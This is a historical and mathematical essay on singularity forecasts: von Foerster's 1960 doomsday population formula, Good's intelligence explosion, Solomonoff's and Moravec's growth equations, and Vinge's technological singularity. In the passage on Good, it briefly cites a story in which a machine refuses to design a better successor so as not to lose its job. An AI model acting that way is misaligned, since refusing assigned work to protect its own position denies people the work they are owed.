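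The one-year floor comes from counting in years, and other units give different dates. The Mechanical Phase lasted 109,573 days, and the square root of that is 331, so the Electric Phase would have lasted 331 days and ended in November 1900. The Ethereal Phase would have ended that December, eight years before Adams wrote. If he had counted in centuries, the two phases would end in 2073 and 2205. In millennia, the Mechanical Phase lasted 0.3, and the square root of that is 0.55, so the phases would get longer and history would be slowing down. The date of 1921 therefore depends on the length of the year, which has no obvious bearing on the history of thought.

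Adams's second rule was that the speed of thought squares from one phase to the next. His example runs 6, 36, 1,296. He wrongly treated the next value, about 1.7 million, as equivalent to "a straight line to infinity". If the speed squares with every phase and the phases settle down to a year each, the number of digits in the speed roughly doubles every year. Together, the two rules therefore describe growth that is faster than any exponential but finite on every date, so it has no finite-time singularity.

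Holding Adams to all this would be unfair, since he left it to physicists to assign the values and said they should try another arrangement if one failed. According to Brooks, Henry "dearly loved paradox" but was intensely serious about his philosophy. The essay is vague about what follows the limit. Thought might enter an indefinitely long stationary period, or people might gain control of cosmic forces, with results as surprising as the change from water to vapour.

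### Why a larger population might grow faster

In *Doomsday*, an article in *Science*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) started from a measurable quantity, population, and an argument about why its growth should speed up. A population of N people grows each year by aN, where a is the birth rate minus the death rate. If a is constant, growth is exponential. Biologists often assume instead that a falls as crowding increases, which gives an S-shaped curve that describes fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes reasonably well.

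The three authors argued that it may not describe creatures that can talk to each other. They put the argument in terms of game theory. Animals that can't communicate well play a game with many players, in which one player's gain is nearly always another's loss. People can form coalitions, and the coalitions can grow until the whole population acts like one player with nature as its only opponent. A bigger coalition may be better at warding off hazards and improving living conditions. In that case a rises with N, and the article proposed the formula

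a = a₀N^(1/k)

where a₀ and k are constants to be found from the data. (This k is not the pace constant of the earlier growth equation.) The number of people added per year is then proportional to N^(1 + 1/k). That exponent is above 1 for every positive k, so the model had a finite-time singularity before the authors looked at any data, and all the data could do was supply a date.

Von Foerster was a leading figure in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves, and his argument reflects that background. Thomas Malthus had expected famine, disease or war to hold population down. *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* (MacEachern, 2026) explains that von Foerster thought people were uniquely able to organise themselves to avoid such checks, and that this success might lead to disaster as the population curve rose towards infinity.

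### The fit and its date

To test the idea, von Foerster and colleagues collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and dropped any that seemed to be copied from one another. They fitted the curve by least squares, the standard method of making the squared errors as small as possible, and got

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the calendar year. The typical deviation was about 7%, which is impressive for a formula with three constants that covers a hundred generations. The authors had called a "a weak function" of N, but a k of 0.99 means that the growth rate is almost exactly proportional to the population. Twice as many people grow twice as fast. The curve is very nearly the r = 2 hyperbola.

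The article refers to the "interesting singularity" that the formula has at about 2027, using the word in its mathematical sense. It was published two years after Ulam's obituary of von Neumann, which it doesn't cite.

The fitted date has a stated error of 5.5 years either way, so it is too imprecise to identify a day of the week. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, interviewed in Gibbs's *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (2026), says that von Foerster picked 13 November because it was his birthday. The decimal .87 covers that day and two or three others. Either the fit landed there by chance, or somebody chose the decimals to match his birthday.

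Even the 5.5-year margin of error is too small, since it assumes that the model is right and covers only the scatter of the data around it. *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page with an interactive version of the formula, points out that a doomsday around 2100 with k = 1.17 also fits reasonably well. The ancient data are uncertain too. TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026) notes that early population figures combine limited archaeological evidence with assumptions about technology and land use, so a curve that passes within 7% of those figures is partly fitted to assumptions.

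Von Foerster and his coauthors were more confident. They wrote that Charlemagne, given the formula and the evidence of his day, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110, and Napoleon to within 30. They put their own margin at about 10 years. The margins shrink mostly because less time was left before the predicted date. The error is about a quarter of the remaining time for Charlemagne and Elizabeth, and about a seventh for Napoleon and the 1960 estimate.

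They also reassured readers that their extrapolation went "only 4 percent" beyond the last observation. That figure comes from comparing the 69 years after 1958 with the 1,958 years before it. Over those 69 years, the population given by the formula rises from 2.7 billion to infinity.

Von Foerster and his co-authors also extrapolated backwards, as a way of "deriving some fun". The formula gives about 200,000 people a million years ago, which is not absurd. It reaches a population of one, a "hypothetical Adam", about 200 billion years ago, long before any estimate of when the universe began. They expected errors of this kind because their assumption about communication means little for remote ancestors.

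Biology also sets a limit at the other end, on how fast a population can grow. If every female, from newborn babies to great-grandmothers, had one child a year and nobody died, the population would grow by at most about 50% a year. The formula gives faster growth than that from late 2024 onwards, when it puts the population at about 90 billion. So it had to fail at least two years before its singularity, even with unlimited food and space.

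### A misprint in the doubling time

In the article's equation 8, the time the population takes to double is the time left until doomsday multiplied by 1 − 2^(−1/k). With k = 0.99, the multiplier is 0.503, close to the expected half, since a hyperbola with r = 2 doubles in exactly half the time left. But equation 13, which is supposed to be the same rule with the numbers filled in, has a multiplier of 0.445.

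The population formula shows that 0.503 is the right multiplier. It gives 2.79 billion people at the start of 1960 and twice that number in 1993, almost 34 years later. The multiplier 0.503 gives the same 34 years, while 0.445 gives 30. The 0.445 would be correct if k were about 1.18, so it may be left over from an earlier fit, though it could just as easily be a slip. The error doesn't affect the date of doomsday, but Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, still puts the doubling time in 1960 at about 30 years.

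### How the forecast did

The table compares the formula's values with the actual population, in billions. The last column is the yearly growth rate the formula requires, which is 0.99 divided by the years left.

| Start of year | Formula | Actual, approximately | Growth rate in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1974 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 1.9% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 | 14% |

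For decades, the formula's main problem was that it predicted too few people. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists two replies in *Science* that made this point, "Is Doomsday on Target?" from 1975 and his own "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" from 1987. For a while, the formula was still more accurate than professional forecasts, which, TechSpot reports, repeatedly underestimated population growth in the 1960s and 1970s.

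Sources disagree about when the formula stopped matching the population. TechSpot says that it tracked the population closely until the late 1970s. MacEachern, a historian, told Gibbs that it began to lose accuracy only around 1993, and *End of the world in 2026?* puts the break around 2000. Willms writes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still ahead of the formula at the halfway point in 1994.

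Most of this disagreement arises because the two curves crossed. In 1974 the actual population was about 13% above the formula's figure. Population growth then slowed while the formula's growth sped up, and the formula caught up in about 1994. The close agreement in the early 1990s was therefore a coincidence.

Anyone watching the growth rate instead of the total population could have suspected a problem some thirty years before the formula overshot. World population doubled from 4 billion in 1974 to 8 billion in 2022, according to Hart (2026), in *News just in*. That is an average increase of 1.44% a year. At the crossing in 1994, the formula gave the correct population but required it to grow by 3% a year, about twice that average. According to TechSpot, the link between population size and growth rate had started to weaken in the mid-1960s, only a few years after the article appeared.

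By this formula, a growth rate of 1.44% a year, the average from 1974 to 2022, puts doomsday 69 years away. That is about as far away as it was in 1960, when the article came out and the formula gave a growth rate of about 1.5%.

On 13 November 2026 there were about 8.3 billion people. The formula gives that population for 2004. The stated error is too small to explain the difference, because moving doomsday to 2032, the end of the error range, and keeping the other constants the same still gives 33 billion people for 13 November 2026.

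### Did the authors believe it?

The article says that our great-great-grandchildren will not starve but "will be squeezed to death". By its formula, each person would still have a square metre of dry land until about eleven hours before the end. Von Foerster and his two co-authors could do this arithmetic, so they probably did not expect anyone to be squeezed to death.

In 2026 the economist Javier Birchenall reviewed von Foerster's forecast in *Science*, in "Demographic 'doomsday' misses the mark". Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, replied that Birchenall fairly describes the model's originality, early successes and eventual failure, but misses that von Foerster's article was tongue-in-cheek. Rocha, who knew von Foerster and had discussed the article with him, writes that von Foerster expected some form of control to intervene, and wanted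 people to act before the planet's finite resources imposed it.

The article largely supports Rocha. Its subtitle says that population will approach infinity "if it grows as it has grown" over the last two millennia, and a conditional forecast isn't wrong when its condition fails. The last part proposes a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold population steady as a thermostat does temperature. The authors argue that people already shape most of their surroundings, so they needn't wait for an external check. They thought the right population level mattered less than finding a way to maintain it.

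Rocha goes further and says that von Foerster's larger point was that past data can't predict systems that adapt. This is harder to find in the text. Von Foerster and his co-authors conclude "with considerable confidence" that technology will keep pace with population for at least three more generations, and say they can predict doomsday to within about ten years. They also call the control mechanism "extraordinarily difficult" to establish, which suggests they didn't expect it to happen. Perhaps that was all part of the performance. Von Foerster had trained as a magician, and MacEachern observes that he never broke character, defending the article with spirit in the letters pages and never writing about human population again.

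His papers suggest that the act could confuse even him. MacEachern found that when Science sent von Foerster a letter it planned to print about the article, he took it for an attack and wrote a withering reply. He had to rewrite the reply in a hurry when he learned that the letter was a joke. An early version of the famous line had people choking to death. Changing this to "squeezed" made the line funnier, which evidently mattered to him and his coauthors.

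### The births that didn't happen

To stop population growth with the peoplo-stat, according to the article, the world would have to cut its birth rate to about half and the average family to "just a little above two children". Hart reports that annual births have fallen from 32 per thousand people in 1960 to 16 now, and the average number of children per woman from five to 2.2. The population is still growing, but Hart cites estimates that it will peak at 10.3 billion towards the end of the century.

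The birth rate thus ended up almost exactly where the authors wanted it, without any mechanism to control it. They had mentioned legislation and heavy taxes on families with more than two children, and had joked about sending people into space. As Cohen told Gibbs, they left out the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children. In their model, growth depended on how well the population as a whole did against nature, not on what individual couples wanted.

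One reader saw this at once, a housewife in Wolfville, Nova Scotia, who wrote to von Foerster in November 1960 after reading about the article in Time. Her letter is in the archive that MacEachern used. She said that the problem of overpopulation "would soon be regulated" if women could have only the children they wanted, but that doctors offered unreliable birth control and the law forced women to go through with unwanted pregnancies. She was middle-aged and pregnant herself, and had two teenage daughters. Von Foerster answered that he agreed wholeheartedly. Her explanation turned out to be a better guide to the next sixty years than the formula.

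*In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026) reports that demographers in dozens of countries now worry more about falling birth rates than about overpopulation.

The idea behind the formula still had some value. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer argued that growth faster than exponential could explain the broad course of population history over about a million years. He relied on a link between large populations and fast growth, which TechSpot reports is weaker when United Nations figures up to 2023 are added. The new figures cover a tiny part of the timeline, but they affect the result strongly because they include the largest populations ever. A fair reading is that larger populations led to faster growth for most of history and then stopped doing so.

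For most of history, better ways of growing food led to more people, who came up with more inventions. This feedback fairly clearly stopped when families no longer grew with their means and better techniques made people richer instead. Machines such as tractors can replace many farmhands, but they can't invent better machines. Technology kept improving, but it no longer made the number of inventors grow faster and faster.

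Growth in the world economy stopped speeding up at about the same time as population growth, which fits the idea that the supply of inventors had been driving both. The timing alone doesn't prove it. The share of people who work in research has gone up, and new ideas may have become harder to find, so the number of people is at best a rough measure of the number of discoveries. But if the idea is right, machines able to do research would be enough for the acceleration to resume without another baby boom, because a richer society could build more of them.

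## Good's ultraintelligent machine and Solomonoff's halving times

The feedback between population and invention needs a growing number of people. The British statistician I. J. Good described a loop that works without more people, in which a machine designs a better machine, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion". He didn't call it a singularity or say that anything would become infinite. Twenty years later, Ray Solomonoff, an American pioneer of the theory of machine learning, wrote an equation in which a quantity does become infinite.

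### From a lizard to Newton

*AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas on the subject, quotes Alan Turing's 1951 prediction that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". Turing was thinking of machines that learn. Machines that build their successors were familiar from science fiction, and *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010), a philosopher's analysis of the argument, mentions a 1932 short story by John Campbell. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, a technical report, Good (1959) wrote that a good enough machine can go to work "designing an even better machine", and that at that point an "explosion" will clearly occur.

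Three years later Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, described the steps. Engineers would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. They could probably match a human baby at many times the expense, and a baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more. They would then educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a "far more economical and larger" one. Good guessed that this would happen in 1978. He also imagined an American and a Russian machine meeting at a summit and deciding to merge.

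A footnote explains that by "explosive" Good meant "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". That standard is finite, since science could meet it by speeding up once and then continuing at the new pace.

### The argument of 1965

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opens by declaring that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He defines it as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". His argument, with the steps he skipped filled in from Chalmers, goes like this:

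1. An ultraintelligent machine is far better than any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the machine can design better machines than any person can.
4. People designed the machine itself, so it can design one better than itself.
5. The new machine is a better designer still, so it can do the same, and so on.

Good concludes that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that the first ultraintelligent machine is "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it is docile enough to tell people how to control it.

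Under Good's definition, the machine has to beat the best mathematician at mathematics and the best poet at poetry by a wide margin, though Good doesn't say how wide. A program that only plays chess or proves theorems doesn't qualify. But the argument depends on almost none of this, since a machine that was hopeless at poetry but better than every engineer at designing machines would start the same chain. The strict definition makes step 1 true by definition, which moves the difficulty into building the first machine. It also makes redundant Good's conclusion that the explosion would leave human intelligence "far behind", because the first machine has by definition already done that before it designs anything.

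Good didn't think the first ultraintelligent machine would be much harder to build than one of ordinary human ability. The computer scientist B. V. Bowden had said on television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because human brains are easier to make "by the usual method". Good agreed that such a machine would be a waste of money, but he thought it fairly probable, without giving a calculation, that one costing twice as much would be ultraintelligent.

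### Step size, time and ceiling

Even if every step is correct, the argument shows only that each machine is better than the last. On some scale of ability, the machines could score 1, 1.1, 1.21, 1.331 and so on, each 10% above the last, and eventually pass any level. They could also score 1, 1.1, 1.15, 1.175 and so on, with each gain half the size of the one before, and never reach 1.2.

The argument also leaves open how long each step takes. If every machine is 10% better than its predecessor but takes ten years to design and build, ability doubles about every 73 years, which is too slow to call an explosion.

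In 1962 Good did consider a low ceiling, at which machines would be superb at storing and finding information but uninspired by the standards of gifted people. He thought it "odds on" that there was no such ceiling. He also mentioned, but played down, the possibility that a brain above a certain size becomes impossible to organise and goes mad. Neither discussion covers a ceiling well above human level, which is the case that matters for how far an intelligence explosion could go.

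Chalmers adds that the machines have to actually do what they are capable of. Good had read a story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. His solution was to let the machine improve itself gradually until nobody would recognise it.

In Good's version the growing quantity is intelligence, for which he has no unit, and it isn't approaching any particular value or date. He gives a date only for the first machine. By 1965 he had moved it from 1978 to "more probable than not" within the twentieth century, and the machine didn't arrive then. The closest he comes to a limit on prediction is writing that the explosion would change society "in an unimaginable way". He valued the machine at one "megakeynes", or a million times what the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth to the world, but admitted that he wasn't sure whether the value was positive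 or negative.

### Solomonoff's milestones

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, broke the road to such machines into stages and estimated the wait for each.

| Milestone | What it is | When |
|---|---|---|
| A | The Dartmouth summer meeting, the start of modern AI research | 1956 |
| B | A general theory of problem solving | 1 to 50 years from 1985, more likely 2 to 25 |
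| C | A machine that can usefully work on improving itself | Perhaps 5 to 10 years after B |
| D | A machine that can read almost any English text and use what it learns | Perhaps 5 to 10 years after B |
| E | Problem solving near human level in mathematics, science and industry | A few years after C and D |
| F | The capacity of the whole computer science community | About 10 years after E |
| G | Many times that capacity | About 11 years after 10,000 human-level machines cost $100 million |

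Milestone E is much easier to meet than Good's definition, because the machine only has to come near human ability, and only in certain fields. Solomonoff relies on copying for the remaining gains in ability. Training the first such machine is expensive, but its memory can be copied directly into a second, which then costs little more than its hardware.

The hardware was getting cheaper too. Solomonoff took the cost of a given amount of computing to halve every four years, and assumed that computer scientists were responsible for this. If machines doubled the number of computer scientists, the halving time would itself halve, to two years. His model has two equations:

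dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

Here c is the size of the computer science community, counting people and machines together, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is the rate of spending on machine scientists. If R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the entire human community. A is 0.1733, which makes x double every four years if c stays at 1. Together the equations give

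dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Once c is large, the c² term dominates and growth is hyperbolic. For any positive R, however small, c goes to infinity at a finite time. Solomonoff gives 4.62 years for R = 1, 11.11 years for R = 0.1 and 21.51 years for R = 0.01, so cutting the budget by 99% makes the wait less than five times as long. (These figures are slightly off. Solving the equation exactly gives 4.52, 11.00 and 21.38 years, but nothing depends on the difference.)

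Solomonoff also estimated dates for the model. He guessed that hardware equal to a human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so 10,000 brains' worth cost $100 billion. Forty years of halving would bring that down to about $100 million. Spending $10 million a year from then on makes R = 0.1, and c would reach what he called the "infinity point" about 11 years later, in 2036, if the software is ready in time.

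### "Infinity is a bit high"

Solomonoff didn't believe in the infinity. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean that the equations break down nearby, and that "infinity is a bit high". He instead estimated growth by a factor of at least 100 within the 11 years.

This claim is only slightly more cautious, because by his equation c reaches 100 only about six weeks before it reaches infinity. By then the cost of computing is halving every 15 days and has halved 13 times in 11 years, whereas at the old rate it would have halved fewer than three times. The factor of 100 therefore also depends on factories being able to produce a new generation of hardware about every two weeks.

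Solomonoff recognized that his projection depended on costs continuing to fall. They had fallen so far because engineers had moved from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits, and he could see enough new technologies coming to cut them by a few more orders of magnitude. Beyond that, he said, there was only "faith" based on past performance. In an afterthought, he said a human-level machine might cost 3 to 10 times more than he had guessed. A factor of 10 would mean a delay of about 13 years. But he thought he had also overestimated, by at least the same factor, how large a machine would need to be to match the community, since "two experts in the same head" work together far better than two in the same room.

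Sandberg (2009) points out in *An overview of models of technological singularity* that this model describes one technical community, not technology in general. But Solomonoff expected the effects to spread. He wrote that a scientific community 100 times as large might produce a century's worth of advances like relativity, aeroplanes, lasers and computers in a single year. He thought very intelligent machines would forecast the results of social action much better than anyone had before, and worried that people would ignore the forecasts. He did not conclude that the future would become unpredictable.

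### Two years, one year, six months

A simpler version of the model has become better known than the original. Suppose machines do all the research behind faster computers, and the first doubling of speed takes them two years. They then work twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on. The doubling times add up to 2 + 1 + 1/2 + ... = 4 years, after which speed is infinite.

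Ord and Chalmers both credit Solomonoff with this argument, but the series isn't in his paper. The community he describes grows because money buys more machines, while in the series the same machines run faster. Chalmers takes his wording of the argument from a 1996 web article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI. Chalmers calls the result a "speed explosion" and notes that it could happen without any gain in intelligence.

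In a 1998 mailing-list post, *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, Yudkowsky said that he had meant the argument as an illustration of positive feedback, not as a forecast, and that it "does not describe a plausible situation". He saw no justification for assuming that the doublings would continue forever. He also thought the argument too pessimistic in one respect, because it ignored increases in intelligence.

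The four-year total rests on several assumptions, and dropping them has very different effects.

The argument assumes that **every doubling takes the same amount of research**. Ord notes that real progress in chips has needed more and more labour and capital. If each doubling takes 50% more research than the one before, the total time for all the doublings rises from 4 years to 8. If it takes 90% more, the total is 40 years. If it takes exactly twice as much, the extra work cancels the extra speed, so every doubling takes two years and growth is exponential, with no singularity. If it takes more than twice as much, each doubling takes longer than the last. Solomonoff's equations have the same threshold, so the singularity depends on whether the work per doubling grows by less than a factor of two.

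The singularity in this argument depends on the assumption that building hardware takes no minimum time. But factories take time to make new chips, however fast the designers think. Suppose each generation takes one extra month that nobody can shorten. Infinitely many generations would then take infinitely many months, so there would be no singularity. Speed would still rise a thousandfold in under five years and then double roughly every month. If the fixed delay were a year, the same thousandfold rise would take about 14 years.

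Delays can also arise outside the factory. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky guesses that giving chip engineers vastly faster computers would cut an 18-month doubling time to perhaps 17 months, because computing power isn't what limits them. Machine engineers would gain more, since faster computers would also speed up their thinking. But they would still have to wait, as people do, for any experiment that can't be sped up.

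**The argument assumes that there is no physical ceiling.** The most obvious objection is that there is one, but this objection makes the least difference to the timing. If the laws of physics stop the process after a millionfold increase in speed, it stops about two minutes before the four years are up. Chalmers accepts that physics rules out the infinity, but sees no reason to think human brains are anywhere near the limits.

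The physical limit therefore removes the infinity from the forecast but otherwise barely changes it. Rising research costs and fixed delays are much more serious problems for it, because they can change what happens in the first few years.

### Moravec's equations

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec asks how much the assumptions can be weakened and still produce a singularity. He starts with world knowledge, W, and computer speed, V. Each new piece of knowledge multiplies speed, so V = e^W. If people add knowledge at a steady pace, speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers add it at a rate proportional to their speed, V goes to infinity in a finite time.

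Moravec's most realistic case has people working steadily alongside the computers, so that dW/dt = 1 + V. For a long time, growth looks like the old exponential. When computers contribute as much as people do, the singularity is exactly one of the old doubling times away, or two years if the doubling time was two years.

He thought V = e^W "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete instead of multiplying its effect. If speed is merely proportional to knowledge (V = W), growth is exponential and there is no singularity. But a singularity occurs if speed is proportional to the square of knowledge, which is a much weaker assumption than V = e^W. The square isn't far-fetched, because knowledge might make each computer faster and also increase the number of computers.

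In a message quoted in Hanson (1999), *Re: Hans Moravec*, the programmer Hal Finney doubted that knowledge would keep growing in proportion to computing power, since returns diminish and coordinating more computers gets harder. How much this matters depends on which of Moravec's equations is used. With V = e^W, knowledge could grow as the hundredth root of computing power and still reach infinity in a finite time, though it would take about a hundred times longer. With V = W², even growth as the square root is slow enough to remove the singularity.

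Moravec's equations are continuous, but Ord restates the result in terms of machine generations. If every generation requires the same amount of research, each one takes two years divided by its designers' speed relative to the first generation.

| Speed of the nth generation | Years for the first four | Total for all generations |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles each time | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 4 years |
| n² | 2, 0.5, 0.22, 0.13 | 3.3 years |
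| n^1.01 | 2, 0.99, 0.66, 0.49 | About 201 years |
| n | 2, 1, 0.67, 0.5 | Infinite |

Exponential improvement therefore isn't necessary. In this example, the n² machines finish sooner than the doubling machines because they are faster from the second generation to the sixth. The doubling machines overtake them in speed only when nearly all the time has passed.

Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, looked for the exact boundary between growth that produces a singularity and growth that doesn't. Since a growth rate of x raised to any power above 1 produces a singularity, he tried rates that exceed x by only a logarithmic factor. If x grows at the rate x(1 + log x), growth is doubly exponential and there is no singularity. Squaring the bracket produces a singularity, an essential one in the mathematical sense. Moravec found that multiplying by further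 logarithms of logarithms made growth faster each time without a singularity, but that raising the last factor to any power above 1 produced one. In Ord's version, machine speeds similarly have to exceed n log(n) log(log(n)) and so on.

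## Vinge's singularity as the arrival of superhuman intelligence

Good and Solomonoff wrote about machines that improve machines, but neither called the result a singularity. Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who taught mathematics at San Diego State University, applied the word to this idea. In a 2001 interview quoted in SF Dictionary's *Singularity*, he recalled first saying "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. He published the idea in a 900-word piece for *Omni* magazine in January 1983. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he calls the piece his "first in-print fling at the Singularity".

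Vinge may not have got the word "singularity" from von Neumann. In the 2001 interview, he mentions Ulam's obituary of von Neumann only when discussing his 1993 paper, for which he had looked for precursors. This suggests, though he doesn't say so, that he found Ulam's sentence about ten years after he started using the word.

### The writer's problem

In *Omni*, Vinge predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own. History would then reach an "impenetrable" turning point, which he compared to "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". People would no longer understand the world. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), a study of long-range predictions about AI, calls this the first published statement that a technological singularity is bound to come. Vinge was less sure how it would come about. He wrote that the process "cannot yet be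 predicted" but was also "not important".

The comparison is loose, because a black hole's event horizon, not its singularity, blocks the view inside. Vinge wanted "singularity" to mean both an obstacle to sight and a failure of the rules, and he continued to use it for both.

In 1983, Vinge drew his evidence from his own field, science fiction. He thought the singularity already troubled writers because it ruled out realistic stories about an interstellar future. To set a story in a comprehensible world more than a century ahead, an author had to have a nuclear war hold back progress in the meantime.

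Vinge had run into the difficulty early. In his story "Bookworm, Run!" (1966), a computer link gives a chimpanzee human intelligence. When he later tried to sell a story about a person with superhuman intelligence, the editor John W. Campbell turned it down, saying, "You can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

Twenty years after his chimpanzee story, Vinge found a way to avoid describing a singularity. In *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), some people skip a stretch of history inside "bobbles", devices that cut them off from time. As the Long Now Foundation describes the plot, they come out to find that civilisation and the rest of humanity have disappeared. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity*, the book implies that a singularity happened while they were away. In later novels he used a "Slow Zone", a region where technology levels off after a few hundred years.

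All this is weak evidence about the real future. A novelist has to supply the thoughts and words of a superhuman character, which is much harder than saying something true about a world that contains one.

### The 1993 paper

Vinge gave the fullest account of his idea at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. He argued that technology would soon create entities with greater than human intelligence, and that progress would speed up once these entities were directing it. They could create still more intelligent entities in less time, as in Good's intelligence explosion. He defined the singularity as "a point where our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

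Vinge's case for the speed-up rests on simulation. Animals adapt mostly through natural selection, which works only by trials in the real world. People can try things out in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought machines that ran such trials faster still would leave people as far behind as people have left other animals.

Vinge listed four ways superhuman intelligence might arise. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks, along with their users, might "wake up". People might become so closely connected to computers that they count as superhuman. Biologists might improve the human brain.

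Vinge counted the variety of routes to superhuman intelligence as a reason for confidence, but the routes aren't independent. He said that the first three depend largely on better hardware, and in notes added in 2003 he said that the fourth, biology, does too, at least indirectly. If hardware had stopped improving, progress on all four would have suffered.

Vinge also expected that amplifying human intelligence would very likely be much easier than building AI from scratch, because human evolution had already solved the hardest problems. But in 2026 the systems closest to superhuman ability are AI programs, and direct links between brains and computers are far behind them.

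Much of Vinge's argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of superhuman intelligence. "Weak superhumanity" is a human-equivalent mind that runs faster. At a million times human speed, it would do a year of thinking in about 32 seconds. "Strong superhumanity" is a better kind of mind, though Vinge admitted that it's hard to say precisely what it would be like. He asked whether a dog's mind, running at very high speed, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of living as a dog.

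The series of ever-shorter doubling times that Chalmers calls a speed explosion requires only weak superhumanity. Vinge's claim that the future becomes incomprehensible requires strong superhumanity, because a fast human mind would still think human thoughts. Someone could therefore accept the speed explosion and still reject Vinge's claim.

The paper also has an argument about competition, which Fisher and Severini say was missing from the Omni piece. Vinge wrote that any advance in automation brings such military, economic and even artistic advantages that a country which forbids it only ensures that somebody else gets it first. He concluded that if the singularity can happen, it will. He may be right about governments, but the argument doesn't show that the singularity is possible. Fisher and Severini add that belief in a coming transformation itself creates pressure to be first, which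 would make the argument partly self-fulfilling.

### Normal progress and superhuman progress

After quoting Ulam, Vinge wrote that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of "normal progress, not the creation of superhuman intellect". Vinge considered superhumanity "the essence of the Singularity". Without it, he expected a glut of technical riches that people would never properly absorb. He took this idea from *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969), Gunther Stent's book about the end of progress.

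Vinge later went further and made superhuman intelligence the cause that von Neumann's version lacked. *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024), published after Vinge's death, includes a 2008 interview in which he said that von Neumann's vision of progress too fast for people to understand probably won't come true unless something smarter than people drives it.

Vinge was right that Ulam's sentence contains nothing about superhuman machines. But in the 2001 interview he also said that von Neumann expected the situation to become unknowable, which isn't in the sentence either. Vinge seems to have read part of his own idea into it.

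Ulam described a trend that appeared to approach some point, while Vinge described an event caused by the creation of superhuman intelligence. In Vinge's account, intelligence passes the human level rather than approaching it as a limit that it may never reach, and history is different afterwards. In principle, someone could date the event if people agreed on what counts as superhuman.

Vinge's singularity does not require anything to become infinite, either. In a written debate organised by the economist Robin Hanson in 1998, Vinge said the word's greatest weakness was probably that it suggests something going to infinity, "which I certainly did not mean", and he liked a critic's alternative, "the transcendence". "Singularity" attracted him because it suggested a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description has to replace it. In his conference notes, *Talk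 for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge (2005) gave the mathematical meaning as a loss of some regularity and the physical meaning as a profound change in the rules. He added "The apocalyptic endpoint of radical optimism" as a third explanation, with a smiley.

### How the word spread

The Whole Earth Review reprinted the 1993 paper that winter, and the term spread through science fiction and beyond, but its meaning varied. SF Dictionary quotes a 1989 story by Marc Stiegler in which the singularity comes when technology changes so fast that trying to keep up overwhelms people. The passage credits Vinge with an idea closer to the one he attributed to von Neumann. In 2011 a New Yorker writer used the word for the moment when AI becomes as strong as human intelligence, "if not stronger", a lower threshold than Vinge's.

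Mockery of the idea spread too. By 1994 the magazine *Science Fiction Eye* was describing a mock illness whose victims talk excitedly about the singularity and call genetic engineering obsolete. A character in Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998) calls the singularity "the Rapture for nerds". Vinge (2010) answered that religious analogies exist in every direction. By then, one of his favourite routes to the singularity was a world full of tiny networked sensors and processors, which he thought had more in common with animism than with the apocalypse.

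### Moves and outcomes

Anyone who could predict every move of the world chess champion could play those moves, and would be as strong as the champion. So a weaker player can't foresee a stronger player's moves in detail, and to that extent Vinge is right that the world after such an event is unforeseeable.

The result is a different matter. Under the Elo system, which chess federations use for ratings, a player rated D points above an opponent should score this share of the points, with a draw counting as half:

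1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

For equally rated players, the expected score is 50%. An Elo lead of 400 points raises it to 91%, and a lead of 800 points raises it to 99%. As the gap widens, the result becomes easier to predict even though the moves become harder to foresee.

This works because everybody knows what a chess player wants. If nobody knows what a superhuman intelligence wants, we can infer from its ability only that it will probably get what it wants. Not knowing its goals is a serious gap, but the people who build such a system might be able to fill it. The rules of chess also help, because a bishop stays on squares of one colour however strong the player is, and the laws of physics would constrain a superhuman engineer in a similar way. Vinge accepted some of this in 1998, when he agreed that people can state clear goals that no intelligence could reach and said he didn't expect superhuman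 minds to compute effectively with infinite numbers.

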